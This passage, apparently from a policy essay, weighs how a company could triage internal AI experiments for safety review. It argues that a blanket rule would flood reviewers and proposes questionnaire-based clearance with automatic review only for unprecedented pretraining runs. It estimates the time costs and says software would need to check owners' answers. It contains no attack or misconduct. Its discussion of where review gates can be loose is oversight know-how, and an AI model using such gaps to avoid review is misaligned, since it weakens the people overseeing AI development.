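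Across a whole company, the rule with the questions would send too many experiments to review, because any experiment that crosses the line goes to review whatever the answers are. In the earlier example, where 9,000 of 10,000 experiments a year use the company's best models, reviewers would still get at least 9,000. A company could instead let good answers clear an experiment that starts from a model it has already tested, and reserve automatic review for pretraining runs larger than any it has done before. This would sort all five experiments correctly and spare experts from reviewing harmless tests on the frontier model.

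If the questions took ten minutes per experiment, answering them for 10,000 experiments would take about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks. A week-long review of each would take about 200 years. Software could fill in some of the answers from a workload log. It would also have to check the owners' answers, because owners may not know what their experiments can reach, as the configuration error behind Anthropic's incidents showed.
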